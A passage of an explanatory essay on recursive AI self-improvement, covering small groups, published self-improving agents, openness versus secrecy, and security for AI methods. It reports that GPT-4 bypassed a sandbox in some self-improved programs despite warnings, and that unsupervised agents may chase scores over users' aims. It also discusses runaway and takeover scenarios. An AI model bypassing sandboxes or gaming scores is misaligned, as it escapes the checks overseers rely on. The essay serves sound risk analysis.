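Raschka's lags are shorter than any of these. The lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks is about what one would expect from a follower that is short of chips but knows all the important methods. The calculation is rough, because total spending includes the chips that serve customers, and Moonshot may have more compute than the two companies in the comparison. But a tenfold advantage from secret methods is hard to reconcile with the measured lags unless followers get most of the benefit in some other way.

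Followers may be copying leading models through distillation or using leaked secrets. Aschenbrenner thought security at American companies was so poor that their secrets could leak. The lag between leaders and followers doesn't show whether a follower worked out a method, read about it, stole it or copied its results. The lag is therefore evidence against his forecast, but it doesn't refute his view of how valuable well-kept secrets would be.

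OpenAI's reasoning method is a better test of Aschenbrenner's claim, because it was the kind of breakthrough he had in mind and the company did keep it secret for a while. At the threefold annual rate, fourteen months of progress is worth slightly less than a fourfold larger cluster. At Ho's tenfold rate, it is worth about a 15-fold larger one. Both figures overstate the method's value, because DeepSeek was also improving its models in other ways during those months. If the higher rate is right, a major secret can be worth roughly what Aschenbrenner claimed, but this one lost most of its value within months of OpenAI releasing the first product that used it.

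Shlegeris is probably closer to the truth about the methods behind today's models. This could change if a company's AI starts making important discoveries and the company no longer needs to release its best models to stay ahead. Followers would then have no outputs to distil and no product from which to learn which ideas work. Shlegeris expects the leading company to become more secretive in that case, and thinks its employees' advantage over outsiders could grow much larger.

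## Could a small group start a runaway from public algorithms?

Once a method is public, groups with far fewer chips than the leading companies can use it too. This has led to a worry about small groups, which goes as follows:

1. Published methods lower the compute needed to reach any given capability.
2. More and more groups can therefore afford an AI that is able to do AI research.
3. Sooner or later, one of them runs the self-improvement loop without safeguards.

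For this to end in a runaway, the loop must also speed up using only the chips that a small group can get. This condition is easy to overlook, and it is the hardest one for such a group to meet.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Suppose training a model that can do AI research takes 10^26 operations today. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, training a model with the same capability will take a twenty-seventh as many operations after three years, or about 3.7 × 10^24. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, it will take a thousandth as many, or 10^23. Estimates of the real rate differ by at least this much.

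The dollar cost depends on chip prices. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, publishes code called *nanochat* that trains a small language model with about 4 × 10^19 operations. Renting the chips for that training costs about $48. The table uses the same price per operation for the larger model.

| | Operations needed | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | $120 million |
| After three years of threefold gains | 3.7 × 10^24 | $4.4 million |
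| After three years of tenfold gains | 10^23 | $120,000 |

A real developer would pay more, because large training runs waste more of their chips' capacity and because data, staff and failed experiments also cost money. But the computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips has doubled about every two years, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). In the paper's example, cheaper chips and better algorithms together cut the cost of training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

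Publication almost certainly helps a small group, but the table probably exaggerates how much. The measured efficiency gains include those from secret methods and better data, and many of the biggest improvements help most in large training runs.

A group can also avoid the cost of training by downloading an open-weight model. The best open models trail the best closed ones by months, so unless developers stop releasing weights, a small group will probably be able to download an AI that can do AI research long before it could afford to train one. The group would then need chips only to run copies of the model and test the ideas they produce.

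### The same methods help the largest developers

Pilz, Heim and Brown agree that capabilities spread in this way, but point out that better algorithms also help the developers who are already ahead. They distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more groups can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders also move ahead. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020) had earlier described both effects for methods that need less data.

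Suppose a capability takes 10^26 operations and efficiency triples every year. A leading company uses 10^26 operations on a model, a smaller company 10^24 and a university laboratory 10^22. The leading company has the capability immediately, the smaller company gets it after about four years and the laboratory after about eight. By then, the leading company's 10^26 operations achieve what would have taken 10^30 at the start.

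The real gap could be wider because leading companies have increased their spending much faster than others and keep some of their discoveries secret. Pilz and colleagues add that if AI becomes good at improving algorithms or chips, the companies with the most compute can assign the most AI workers to that task.

The gap between the leaders and everyone else narrows if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so the leaders now have little to gain from better algorithms, which still help everyone else a lot. Nobody knows of a similar ceiling that AI research is about to reach.

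A small group could still reach a dangerous capability, but it would get there late. If AI of a certain level can sustain a runaway, the leading companies will have had such AI for months or years before a small group does. A small group is therefore unlikely to start the first runaway, but it might start one that the leading companies had deliberately avoided.

### What published programs have achieved

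Several research groups have published programs that improve themselves or other AI systems, and most cost little to run. These programs are the best evidence of what someone can do with public methods and a modest budget.

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program that improves other programs. It gives a language model a piece of code and a description of how the code will be scored, prompts it for better versions, and keeps the one with the highest score. The researchers then had the program improve its own code.

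With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the language model, the program got better over one to three rounds at finding a hidden rule in noisy data. One improved version also beat the original on five other tasks, raising the score from 21 to 75 percent on a standard type of logic problem. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average performance fell over successive rounds. The experiments covered too few rounds to show where the gains would level off. Zelikman and colleagues write that this is "not full recursive self-improvement" because GPT-4 itself never changed.

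The best-known successor is a program that rewrites the software around a language model, such as its tools for editing files and its instructions for checking its work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took the name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but dropped the requirement to prove that a change is an improvement. Their program tests each change instead:

1. It picks a coding agent from an archive, which at first contains only one. It favours agents that score well and have few descendants.
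2. The agent reads the records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on a set of programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Its best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent that people had designed for the same language model, but was worse than the best closed ones.

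Only part of this gain came from self-improvement. When the original agent made all the changes, rather than the improved agents, the score still reached 39 percent, at a cost of about $10,000. Letting the agents improve themselves therefore added 11 of the 30 percentage points and more than doubled the cost. It also seemed to delay the levelling off, since the version without it made most of its gains early. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would keep improving.

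The language model stayed the same throughout, which limits how far such a program can go. The improved software also helped some other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 percent for the original software. But the software that the program developed for Polyglot raised the same model's score on that benchmark by only about one point. Good software can make up for some of a model's weaknesses, but after that, further improvement requires a better model.

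The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its own procedure for choosing which agents to modify, but other programs can change more of themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can change their own improvement procedures. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. These systems still mostly change the software around a model.

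### Programs that search for better algorithms

Other programs look for better algorithms instead of better agents. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs with their scores, asks a language model to edit some of the good ones, tests the results and adds them to the database. Google kept its code private, but others soon wrote open versions. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes one of them, OpenEvolve, and notes that testing the candidates often takes more computing than any other step. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) presents another open version, which needs fewer attempts and beat AlphaEvolve's solution to a circle-packing problem.

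In this basic design, neither the language model nor the search procedure changes. The system produces a better algorithm for one problem. That algorithm feeds back into AI development only if the problem is part of that work, such as making training code run faster.

Karpathy (2026) chose such a problem in *autoresearch*, which gives an AI agent one chip and one file of code that trains a small language model. The agent edits the file, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the model predicts text better, and tries again. It can run about 100 experiments in a night, which would cost about $25 at *nanochat*'s chip prices, plus the fee for using the agent.

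In Karpathy's own trial, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the same 20 changes made a somewhat larger model train 11 percent faster. Before autoresearch, *nanochat*'s public leaderboard stood at 2.02 hours. By March 14, 2026, it had two autoresearch entries and a time of 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, a service that automatically summarises code.

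Some critics said that AI companies had used automated searches like this for years. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker because they couldn't write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments or look things up online. A bigger limitation, as Kahn points out, is that the agent improves a different and much less capable model. Karpathy says talking to that model is like talking to a kindergartener. It can't take over the research, so the loop stops after one step unless somebody applies the discoveries to a model as capable as the agent. Karpathy expects the leading companies to do this by testing promising ideas on larger and larger models, but a small group doesn't have enough chips to do the same.

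*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the same approach can go with much better agents. Its nine contests were built on Karpathy's code, and each had a different goal, such as a smaller model or faster training. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each search could run up to 100 experiments on one chip, each with up to ten minutes of training.

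The best program cut the computation per fragment of text from 239 million operations to 52 million while keeping its predictions above a fixed standard. Total training computation didn't fall by the same factor of 4.6, because a program that does less work on each fragment can read more text in the same ten minutes. A separate search for speed cut the time needed to reach the standard from 600 seconds to 210.

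Some searches levelled off early. Four of the search methods cut the training time to 270 seconds and no further, one of them after only 12 experiments. Measurements came only every 30 seconds, so they may hide small gains. Other searches were still finding improvements near the end.

Chen and colleagues then took six of the winning programs and trained their models for an hour instead of ten minutes. The programs they tracked in detail stayed ahead of the original for most of the hour, but all six finished behind it. The agents had tuned the programs to learn quickly and then nearly stop, which works well only when training ends after ten minutes. The ideas behind the programs still helped in longer training. When an agent could choose from all the discoveries and adapt them for an hour of training, the resulting model's error was 2.8 percent lower than the original's for the same amount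 of computation.

The contests also suggest that the language model matters more than the program around it. With either model, the second-best method was simply to try one change at a time and keep whatever worked. It beat several elaborate systems with teams of agents or evolving populations. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports a similar result for programs like AlphaEvolve. If simple methods do this well, a small group gains little from the published designs that it couldn't write itself, but it does need access to a very good model.

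At least one published project does change a model's weights. In *RSI-Master* (2026), AI agents get 12 hours to improve open-weight Qwen models through further training, using one advanced chip for the smaller model or eight slower chips for the larger one. This is closer to what AI companies do, and a small group could afford it. But the agents run on other models, so their own abilities don't improve.

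These programs show that cheap, public software can automate parts of AI research, but no AI in these experiments trained a better version of itself and then handed the research over to it. The experiments provide little evidence about whether the whole loop would accelerate, because each leaves out the most expensive step, training a new leading model.

### Would the group use safeguards?

The Darwin Gödel Machine ran its agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect, with time limits and a record of every change. Anyone who downloads the code can remove these precautions. Karpathy's instructions for autoresearch suggest that users "disable all permissions", presumably so that the agent doesn't keep stopping to ask. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that such an agent then makes hundreds of decisions in a row with nobody watching, and that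 it may pursue the score instead of what its user wanted.

A self-improving program can also remove a safeguard without anyone asking it to. Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-4 write 10,000 improved versions of their starting program, which ran code in a sandbox. In 0.42 percent of them, GPT-4 bypassed the sandbox, usually with a comment that this was more efficient. Adding a warning not to change the sandbox setting didn't help. The rate is low and the model is old, but when a program runs for thousands of rounds, a single bypass is enough to let code run outside the sandbox.

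Researchers' attitudes differ too. ICLR, a leading AI conference, was due to host a workshop on recursive self-improvement in April 2026, and the organisers expected more than 500 people. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told the online magazine Foom that it was "unconscionable" that this research was happening, and complained that people treated it like an obscure mathematical problem. Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, agreed that they could emphasise safety more clearly, but said the field was at an early stage and safety research would be very welcome.

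If many groups could run the self-improvement loop, some would very likely do it carelessly, even if none were malicious.

### Byrnes's scenario

The discussion so far assumes that AI will keep developing along its current path, with large language models that need huge numbers of chips. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks superintelligence will come from a different approach. In 2025 he argued that the work still needed to reach it is being done by researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results and code. In his scenario, they eventually find a new kind of learning algorithm that needs far less hardware. Once it is well developed, tens of thousands of groups would probably be able to train a superintelligence from scratch.

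The human brain is the main reason to take seriously the possibility that a small group could start a runaway. Forethought's simulation used an estimate of 10^24 operations for everything a person learns in a lifetime. At *nanochat*'s price, that many operations would cost about $1.2 million. Spread over 30 years, they come to about 10^15 a second, roughly the capacity of one or two of the same chips. If an algorithm were as efficient as the brain, a group with 100 chips could run about 65 AI researchers at human speed.

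One objection is that nobody has found such an algorithm. Another is that most of the measured progress in language models has come from changes that help most at large scale. That progress is good evidence about language models, but it can't settle the question because Byrnes expects a different kind of algorithm.

Another objection is that the brain comparison leaves out evolution. The figure of 10^24 covers one person's learning, but not the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced a brain able to learn so well. Researchers might need an enormous number of experiments to find an equally good design, and a large company would then probably find it first. But the difficulty of the search mainly affects who makes the discovery and when. If the discoverer published the algorithm, nobody else would have to repeat the search.

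Even if learning became much more efficient, running a highly capable model might still take a lot of hardware. A small model can store only a limited amount of information, however well it learns. Judging by the brain, the hardware requirement could be modest, but estimates of how much computation a brain does are very uncertain.

Finally, the largest companies read the same papers. With a million chips and the same algorithm, a company could run 10,000 times as many AI researchers as the group with 100 chips. This performance effect is less reassuring here than for language models. If a superintelligence could run on 100 chips, a single careless group might cause a disaster, even if others had much more powerful systems.

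Byrnes's scenario doesn't follow from any current trend, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely it is. But rules that apply only to large computing clusters wouldn't cover it, so some proposals would also ban research into training advanced AI on consumer hardware.

### Who could start a runaway?

With the algorithms known today, a small group doesn't have enough chips to start a runaway. It can already get good algorithms, though, and it will probably be able to download a model capable of doing AI research. It might well skip the safeguards.

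In the economists' basic model, r determines whether the loop accelerates, and the number of chips determines how fast it starts. Suppose a leading company's first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and a small group starts from the same algorithms with a thousandth of the chips. If progress is proportional to research effort, the group's first doubling takes 1,000 years. With Forethought's exponent of 0.3, it takes about eight years. Even eight years is optimistic, because the exponent assumes an unchanged supply of chips for experiments, and the group would have fewer. The group would make faster progress by waiting for others to publish their improvements.

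A well-funded company has a better chance than a small group. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, reports that a new company, Recursive Superintelligence, raised more than $650 million within a few months. Jeff Clune, one of its founders, also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine. He puts the chance of self-improving AI at about 10 percent within two years and 50 percent within five.

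If the company spent half of that money renting chips at *nanochat*'s price, it could perform about 2.7 × 10^26 operations, enough to train one model of the size in the earlier example and run a fair number of experiments. But Anthropic spent about 15 times the company's funding on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. A company of this size would need either an unusually good idea or a loop that depends much less on large experiments than the evidence suggests.

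A small group would also need AI that can work without people. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford, told Schlak that people still choose which part of the code the AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. An AI that can't tell whether a change has helped may stop improving after the first round. More money doesn't directly solve this problem, though better models might.

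A state with large computing clusters is in much the same position as a leading AI company. It is equally unclear whether its self-improvement loop would accelerate, and it could run one in secret, with or without safeguards. Such a state depends least on published research, because it can hire experts, order domestic companies to hand over their methods, or steal weights from foreign ones. Public algorithms would save it time and money, but it could probably manage without them. A state with few chips would face the same limits as a company like Recursive Superintelligence, and would gain more from publication.

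## Does open publication make a runaway more or less dangerous?

Publication matters even if no small group can start a runaway, because it affects how far ahead the leading company is and how much outsiders know about its work. People who want less openness mostly fear a careless developer, while those who want more mostly fear that a company or government will gain enormous power while nobody else can see what it is doing.

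### Bostrom's analysis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that he knew of no earlier academic work on the question. He uses "openness" mostly to mean releasing code promptly and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas freely.

Bostrom expects the short-term effects of open publication to be good. Any number of people can use an algorithm at once, so publishing it spreads the benefits at almost no cost. A rule forcing companies to publish might reduce their investment in research, because competitors could copy their findings. But companies have other reasons to publish. Talented researchers want to build a reputation, and a company keeps a head start while others work out how to use its idea. Bostrom's best guess is that companies speed up AI progress somewhat when they choose to publish more.

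The long-term effects worry him more. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in chips and data, so the race is closer. Suppose making a finished system safe takes another six months. A company with a year's lead can do that work and still be ahead, but one with a three-month lead must either skip it or let a less careful rival overtake it.

A short lead also makes it harder for a company to accept a safety measure that weakens its AI. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If better algorithms cut the cost of running a model threefold a year, a company would need a lead of about four years to make up for that slowdown. If they cut it tenfold a year, it would need a two-year lead. The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones.

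This argument supports secrecy only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety. A long lead lets a company pause without being overtaken, but the company could also use that time to get further ahead.

Openness may also leave less time to prepare. Safety research is already fairly open, so it gains less than other AI research when companies publish more. Bostrom thinks this effect is weak because a little more openness would change the speed of progress only modestly. But in Burtsev's model, two laboratories that share methods could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone, which is a reason to doubt that the change would be modest.

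### Openness about what?

Bostrom's concern about a closer race applies to algorithms and code, but he thinks sharing safety techniques is clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Outsiders may be especially useful with safety, because developers can fool themselves about it more easily than about capability, which they can test more directly.

He also favours openness about a project's goals and who controls it. Rivals have less reason to cut corners to win if they expect to share the benefits of a competitor's success.

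Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare, but it can also intensify the race. For example, OpenAI's release of o1 encouraged rivals to build reasoning models, even though the company had kept its method secret.

One compromise is to publish early and stop when AI becomes dangerous. Bostrom sees some sense in this, because whatever a company publishes many years in advance would probably have spread by then. But a company that can stop publishing whenever it likes can't credibly promise to share advanced AI. Now that AI does part of the work of AI research, the early period, when openness does little harm, may also be ending.

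### Would one project pull far ahead?

Publishing an improvement keeps projects level only if the others can use it in time. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about this in a long debate in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability". By "local" he meant inside one AI system.

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky argued that AI systems would have trouble sharing what they learned. Two differently designed programs that saw the same apple would store the information in different forms. A program could change its own code much more easily than translate the change for another program, so its improvements, and the further gains they made possible, would stay inside it. He accepted that systems could trade general insights more easily, but only if they already understood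 AI theory. He expected a takeoff to start before there were many such systems.

Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies usually start with many incompatible designs and then settle on a few standards. Groups that share a standard can build on one another's improvements, and they rarely lose to someone who starts from scratch. He also expected leaks to limit any one developer's lead, and suggested that developers who feared losing could buy shares in one another's projects. He thought the world economy might one day grow a hundred or a thousand times faster than it does now, after a transition lasting several years, but he expected many projects to grow together.

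AI has so far developed more as Hanson expected. Nearly all leading language models use the transformer, so an improvement that works for one company often works for another. Distillation can transfer some of what a model has learned, even to a model with a different design. Merging two models directly is harder. One participant in a discussion of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* pointed to methods that average the weights of several networks, but another objected that the networks must have shared the early part of their training.

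One project could still pull far ahead if progress became much faster than the spread of ideas. Suppose better algorithms and more chips together give the leader a 12-fold gain each year. A rival three months behind has slightly more than half the leader's effective computing power. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the rival is still three months behind, the leader has about 500 times as much as the rival. Immediate publication would shorten the delay, but only for rivals that have enough chips and can adopt each method before the leader moves on to the next.

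Even if improvements did spread, people might not be safe. Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs could install one another's improvements but humans could not, so a community of AIs could outpace humanity. Some supporters of openness hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubts this, partly because developers who share code may build AIs with the same flaw, which could all fail in the same way.

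### The case against secrecy

If a self-improving AI can turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, keeping its methods secret could give a few people control over everyone else. Customers could still use the products of the company that developed it, but the company could withdraw them in a crisis. It could also train an AI to be secretly loyal to its executives or to a government. Nobody outside would know, even if armies and public services relied on that AI.

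Outside inspectors can't easily solve this problem while companies decide what to show them. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay in Planned Obsolescence by a METR staff member, describes how hard it was to assess risks at several leading companies. METR had to explain in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish bore on the risk of losing control of AI, which ruled out requests as basic as "describe your training process in detail". Company lawyers reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A friend of the writer compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

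Secrecy can also make a race worse. Companies that can't see what their rivals are doing may each assume that the others are taking dangerous shortcuts, and decide that they have to take them too.

But publishing algorithms may not spread power very widely. It doesn't give anyone chips, so if progress depends on large experiments, the companies with the most chips will still be ahead. Bostrom thinks that if progress depends instead on one last insight, openness could make a small group more likely to take control. In a completely closed race, a small group would have to make every discovery itself and would almost certainly lose. If everything except the last insight is public, a group with 1 percent of the researchers has roughly a 1 percent chance of finding that insight first.

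### The AI 2040 plan

The most detailed proposal for openness is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July 2026. Its "Plan A" is a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the proposal's six authors, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" (*First look*).

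A supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, describes how this would work. Companies would train models in monitored data centres and publish nearly all of their code, algorithms and experiments. Anyone could buy computing time there and run experiments on the newest models. The weights, some of the training data and some settings would go into a database that no person could view. To make weights harder to steal, the data centre would send out only about a megabyte per second, and the public could see all of it. At that rate, a two-terabyte model would take more than three weeks to copy, even if nothing else left the building.

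The AI Futures Project expects three main benefits:

- **Better rules.** Governments now depend heavily on company employees for technical advice about the companies they want to regulate. If the evidence were public, independent researchers and rival companies could check it.
- **Fewer abuses of power.** A company would find it much harder to train hidden loyalties into a model if outsiders could follow every step of the training.
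- **Less reason to race.** A company would gain less from a risky new method if its competitors could copy it at once. For example, companies might stop trying to build models that reason in a form people can't read, which could make them more capable but harder to monitor.

The supplement includes a very rough estimate that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under this plan. Much of what didn't leak would be things like large datasets. The figure falls to 47 percent if researchers and government auditors work inside a secure site and release only censored reports. It falls to 14 percent if the researchers can't leave the site or communicate with anyone outside. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it has no security expertise. But if the estimates are roughly right, moderate secrecy would remove most public scrutiny while nearly half the progress still leaked.

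The plan's supporters admit that it has drawbacks. Published methods would help secret projects. Companies might avoid safety tests that could embarrass them, because they couldn't hide the results. Leading companies would also lose some of their most valuable property, and the United States would lose part of its lead over China. The AI Futures Project accepts these drawbacks because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects.

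One reply to *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, raises two further objections. People could use newly published techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerously capable, so protecting the weights of new models may not be enough. Companies would still have a reason to race, because being first is valuable even when others can copy the method.

Another critic, who supports open AI science, worries about what governments would do with the information. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that the plan has no procedure for deciding which research to ban, beyond bargaining between powerful countries. The plan also lets governments monitor most use of AI, which could itself concentrate power. Kokotajlo's team replied that the surveillance risks would be worse under most alternatives, which have fewer leading companies and less public scrutiny.

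The plan combines openness with inspections and limits on research, which are supposed to prevent the close race that Bostrom fears. It doesn't support publishing everything under current conditions, because if companies published their methods without such a deal, the race would become closer without those safeguards.

### Publication can't be undone

A mistaken decision to publish a method is much harder to correct than a mistaken decision to keep it secret, because a company can publish later but can't make other people forget what they have read. This is a reason to wait when the danger is uncertain.

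The danger also depends on how many groups receive the method. Suppose each group that could run a dangerous self-improvement loop has a 1 percent chance of making a catastrophic mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 5 percent with five groups and more than 99 percent with five hundred. Bostrom similarly argues that if hundreds of groups have a technology for which attack is easier than defence, the outcome can be terrible even if most of them behave well.

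This argument is weaker if the need for chips keeps the number of capable groups small, or if other developers' AI could stop a careless group before it did much harm.

Secrecy can have irreversible effects as well. If a company uses a secret method to gain overwhelming power, the rest of the world may never get another chance to object. Waiting to publish is the cautious choice only if nobody gains that kind of power in the meantime.

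### A game about starting first

Companies and countries might start a runaway they consider dangerous because they expect a rival to start one anyway. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses game theory to examine this reasoning. Some people at an AI safety event in October 2026 had compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Conitzer shows that the comparison is right only under certain assumptions.

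In the game, two sides each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the side that does it and nothing to the other, but it causes expected damage, *d*, to both. The table shows your payoff in two versions. In one, the damage doubles if both sides start. In the other, it stays the same, because self-improvement is either disastrous or harmless regardless of who starts it.

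| | Damage adds up | Damage doesn't add up |
|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2*d* | 1 − *d* |
| Only you start | 1 − *d* | 1 − *d* |
| Only your rival starts | −*d* | −*d* |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 |

If damage adds up, starting changes your payoff by 1 − *d* whatever your rival does, so you can ignore the rival when you decide. When *d* is 1/4, both sides start and each gains 1/2. When *d* is 3/4, both still start, but each ends up 1/2 worse off than if neither had, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When *d* is 3/2, starting hurts you more than it helps, so neither side starts.

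If damage doesn't accumulate when both sides start, your best choice depends on how likely you think your rival is to start. With *d* at 3/2, you lose 1/2 by starting, whatever the rival does. If you hold back, you lose nothing if the rival also holds back, but 3/2 if the rival starts. If the rival starts with probability *p*, you lose 3/2 × *p* on average by holding back, so starting is better once *p* is above 1/3.

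In general, the threshold is 1 − 1/*d*, which is 2/3 if the damage *d* is 3 and 9/10 if it is 10. A side that expects a worse disaster therefore needs to be surer that its rival will start. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions. For example, if a second start adds half as much damage as the first, the threshold for *d* = 3/2 is 2/3 instead of 1/3.

Conitzer compares the second version to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but neither would light one if they lived there alone. If one expects the other to light candles anyway, holding back won't save the house, so that neighbour might as well enjoy some too. Both can end up lighting candles even though both would prefer that neither did. Conitzer suggests that AI companies could reach this outcome because they are used to everyone pushing ahead with less dangerous AI.

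Publishing methods can push a side over the threshold for starting. Suppose you think your rival has a 50 percent chance of having the methods it needs, and a 50 percent chance of starting if it has them. Then *p* is 1/4, and with *d* at 3/2 you should hold back. If you learn that the rival has the methods, *p* rises to 1/2 and you should start, even though neither side has become more reckless and your estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

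But if you can see what your rival is doing, *p* may fall. Suppose inspections convince you that a rival with the methods has only a 20 percent chance of starting. You should then hold back, even though you know it could start. The AI 2040 plan relies on this effect being stronger than the effect of sharing methods. The game also supports Bostrom's distinction between kinds of openness, because a company can reveal its plans and let inspectors in without publishing its algorithms.

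Restraint is harder with more rivals. If eight rivals decide independently and each has only a 5 percent chance of starting, the chance that at least one starts is about 34 percent, just above the threshold of 1/3.

The game simplifies real decisions by leaving out any reward for being first, which would strengthen the case for starting if a rival were close behind. Companies may also drift into self-improvement without ever clearly deciding to start. *d* is a guess because, as Conitzer emphasises, people don't yet understand the risks.

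### When each side is right

Openness is safer if progress speeds up gradually, only a few groups have enough chips to run the self-improvement loop, and alignment (making AI do what people intend) is fairly easy. Rivals then have time to adopt published methods, outsiders have time to find mistakes, and governments have only a few projects to watch. Safety measures slow a project so little that no group falls behind by using them. The main remaining danger is that a few people control the AI, and secrecy makes that more likely.

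Secrecy is safer if alignment requires a long delay or a large loss of performance, and a careful developer is far enough ahead to accept either. If the leader is careless, secrecy only protects it from scrutiny. Secrecy is also safer if many groups could run a dangerous loop, because one careless group might cause a disaster.

A very fast takeoff strengthens both arguments. Within weeks, a careful leader could get far enough ahead to have the time it needs, but a ruthless one could become too powerful to stop. Publication would help only if someone could read the results and intervene just as quickly. If alignment is too hard to solve within any realistic lead, neither openness nor secrecy makes a runaway safe, and the only good option is for nobody to start one.

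For current language models, the case for openness looks stronger. A shortage of chips limits how many groups could run the loop, and a lead of a few months is too short for the kind of pause Bostrom had in mind. This judgement would change if publication greatly sped up the whole field, but nobody has measured that effect.

Byrnes expects a kind of algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Keeping such an algorithm secret would be much safer than publishing it, at least until there was a defence against careless users. But researchers may not recognise it when they find it, because it could first appear as a small improvement on a toy problem, and they routinely publish such results.

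## Can AI companies keep their methods secret?

A company that recognises a dangerous method may still be unable to keep it secret, because some methods are simple enough for an engineer to explain in one conversation. In mixture-of-experts, for example, a router sends each fragment of text to a few parts of the network.

### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. A company can keep them on a few servers and limit how fast data leaves the building. At the AI 2040 plan's limit of about a megabyte per second, copying the weights out would take weeks, but a page of text would take a few thousandths of a second.

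*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues), examines how a company could protect its methods. It found no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to guard. A custom training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is fairly hard to steal, but someone could have given away the central idea of the transformer in an overheard phone call. Methods also exist in many places at once, including laptops, internal messages, slides and people's memories.

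A stolen method is less useful at first than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and engineers. But the method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

The RAND report lists 44 ways to steal a method, in nine categories ranging from stolen passwords and bribery to compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Thirty-eight of them could also be used to steal a model's weights. Most of the other six involve what people say, see or remember, such as a former employee's knowledge or a screen visible over someone's shoulder. Experts judged several of the 44 feasible even for an amateur, because they depend on mistakes such as badly configured systems and exposed passwords.

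### Five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the last. Each level also requires everything from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of what the company must do | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with a few days and up to $1,000 | Two-step logins, software that detects intruders | Very small |
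| 2 | One skilled person with several weeks and $10,000 | Encrypted devices, exit procedures for departing staff, sensitive research shared only with teams that need it | Small |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal access lists, no personal devices or USB sticks, monitoring of staff for unusual behaviour | Noticeable limits on flexibility |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's help | Networks cut off from the internet, rooms shielded against radio signals, limits on travel and remote work | A different way of working |
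| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and $1 billion | Government-style vetting, no remote work, living quarters on site | Security comes before keeping systems running |

Level 4 is intrusive for employees, who have to report certain relationships, get approval for what they publish, and take compulsory holidays so that irregularities come to light while they are away. The company may also plant false information to trace leaks. Even level 5 offers no guarantee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

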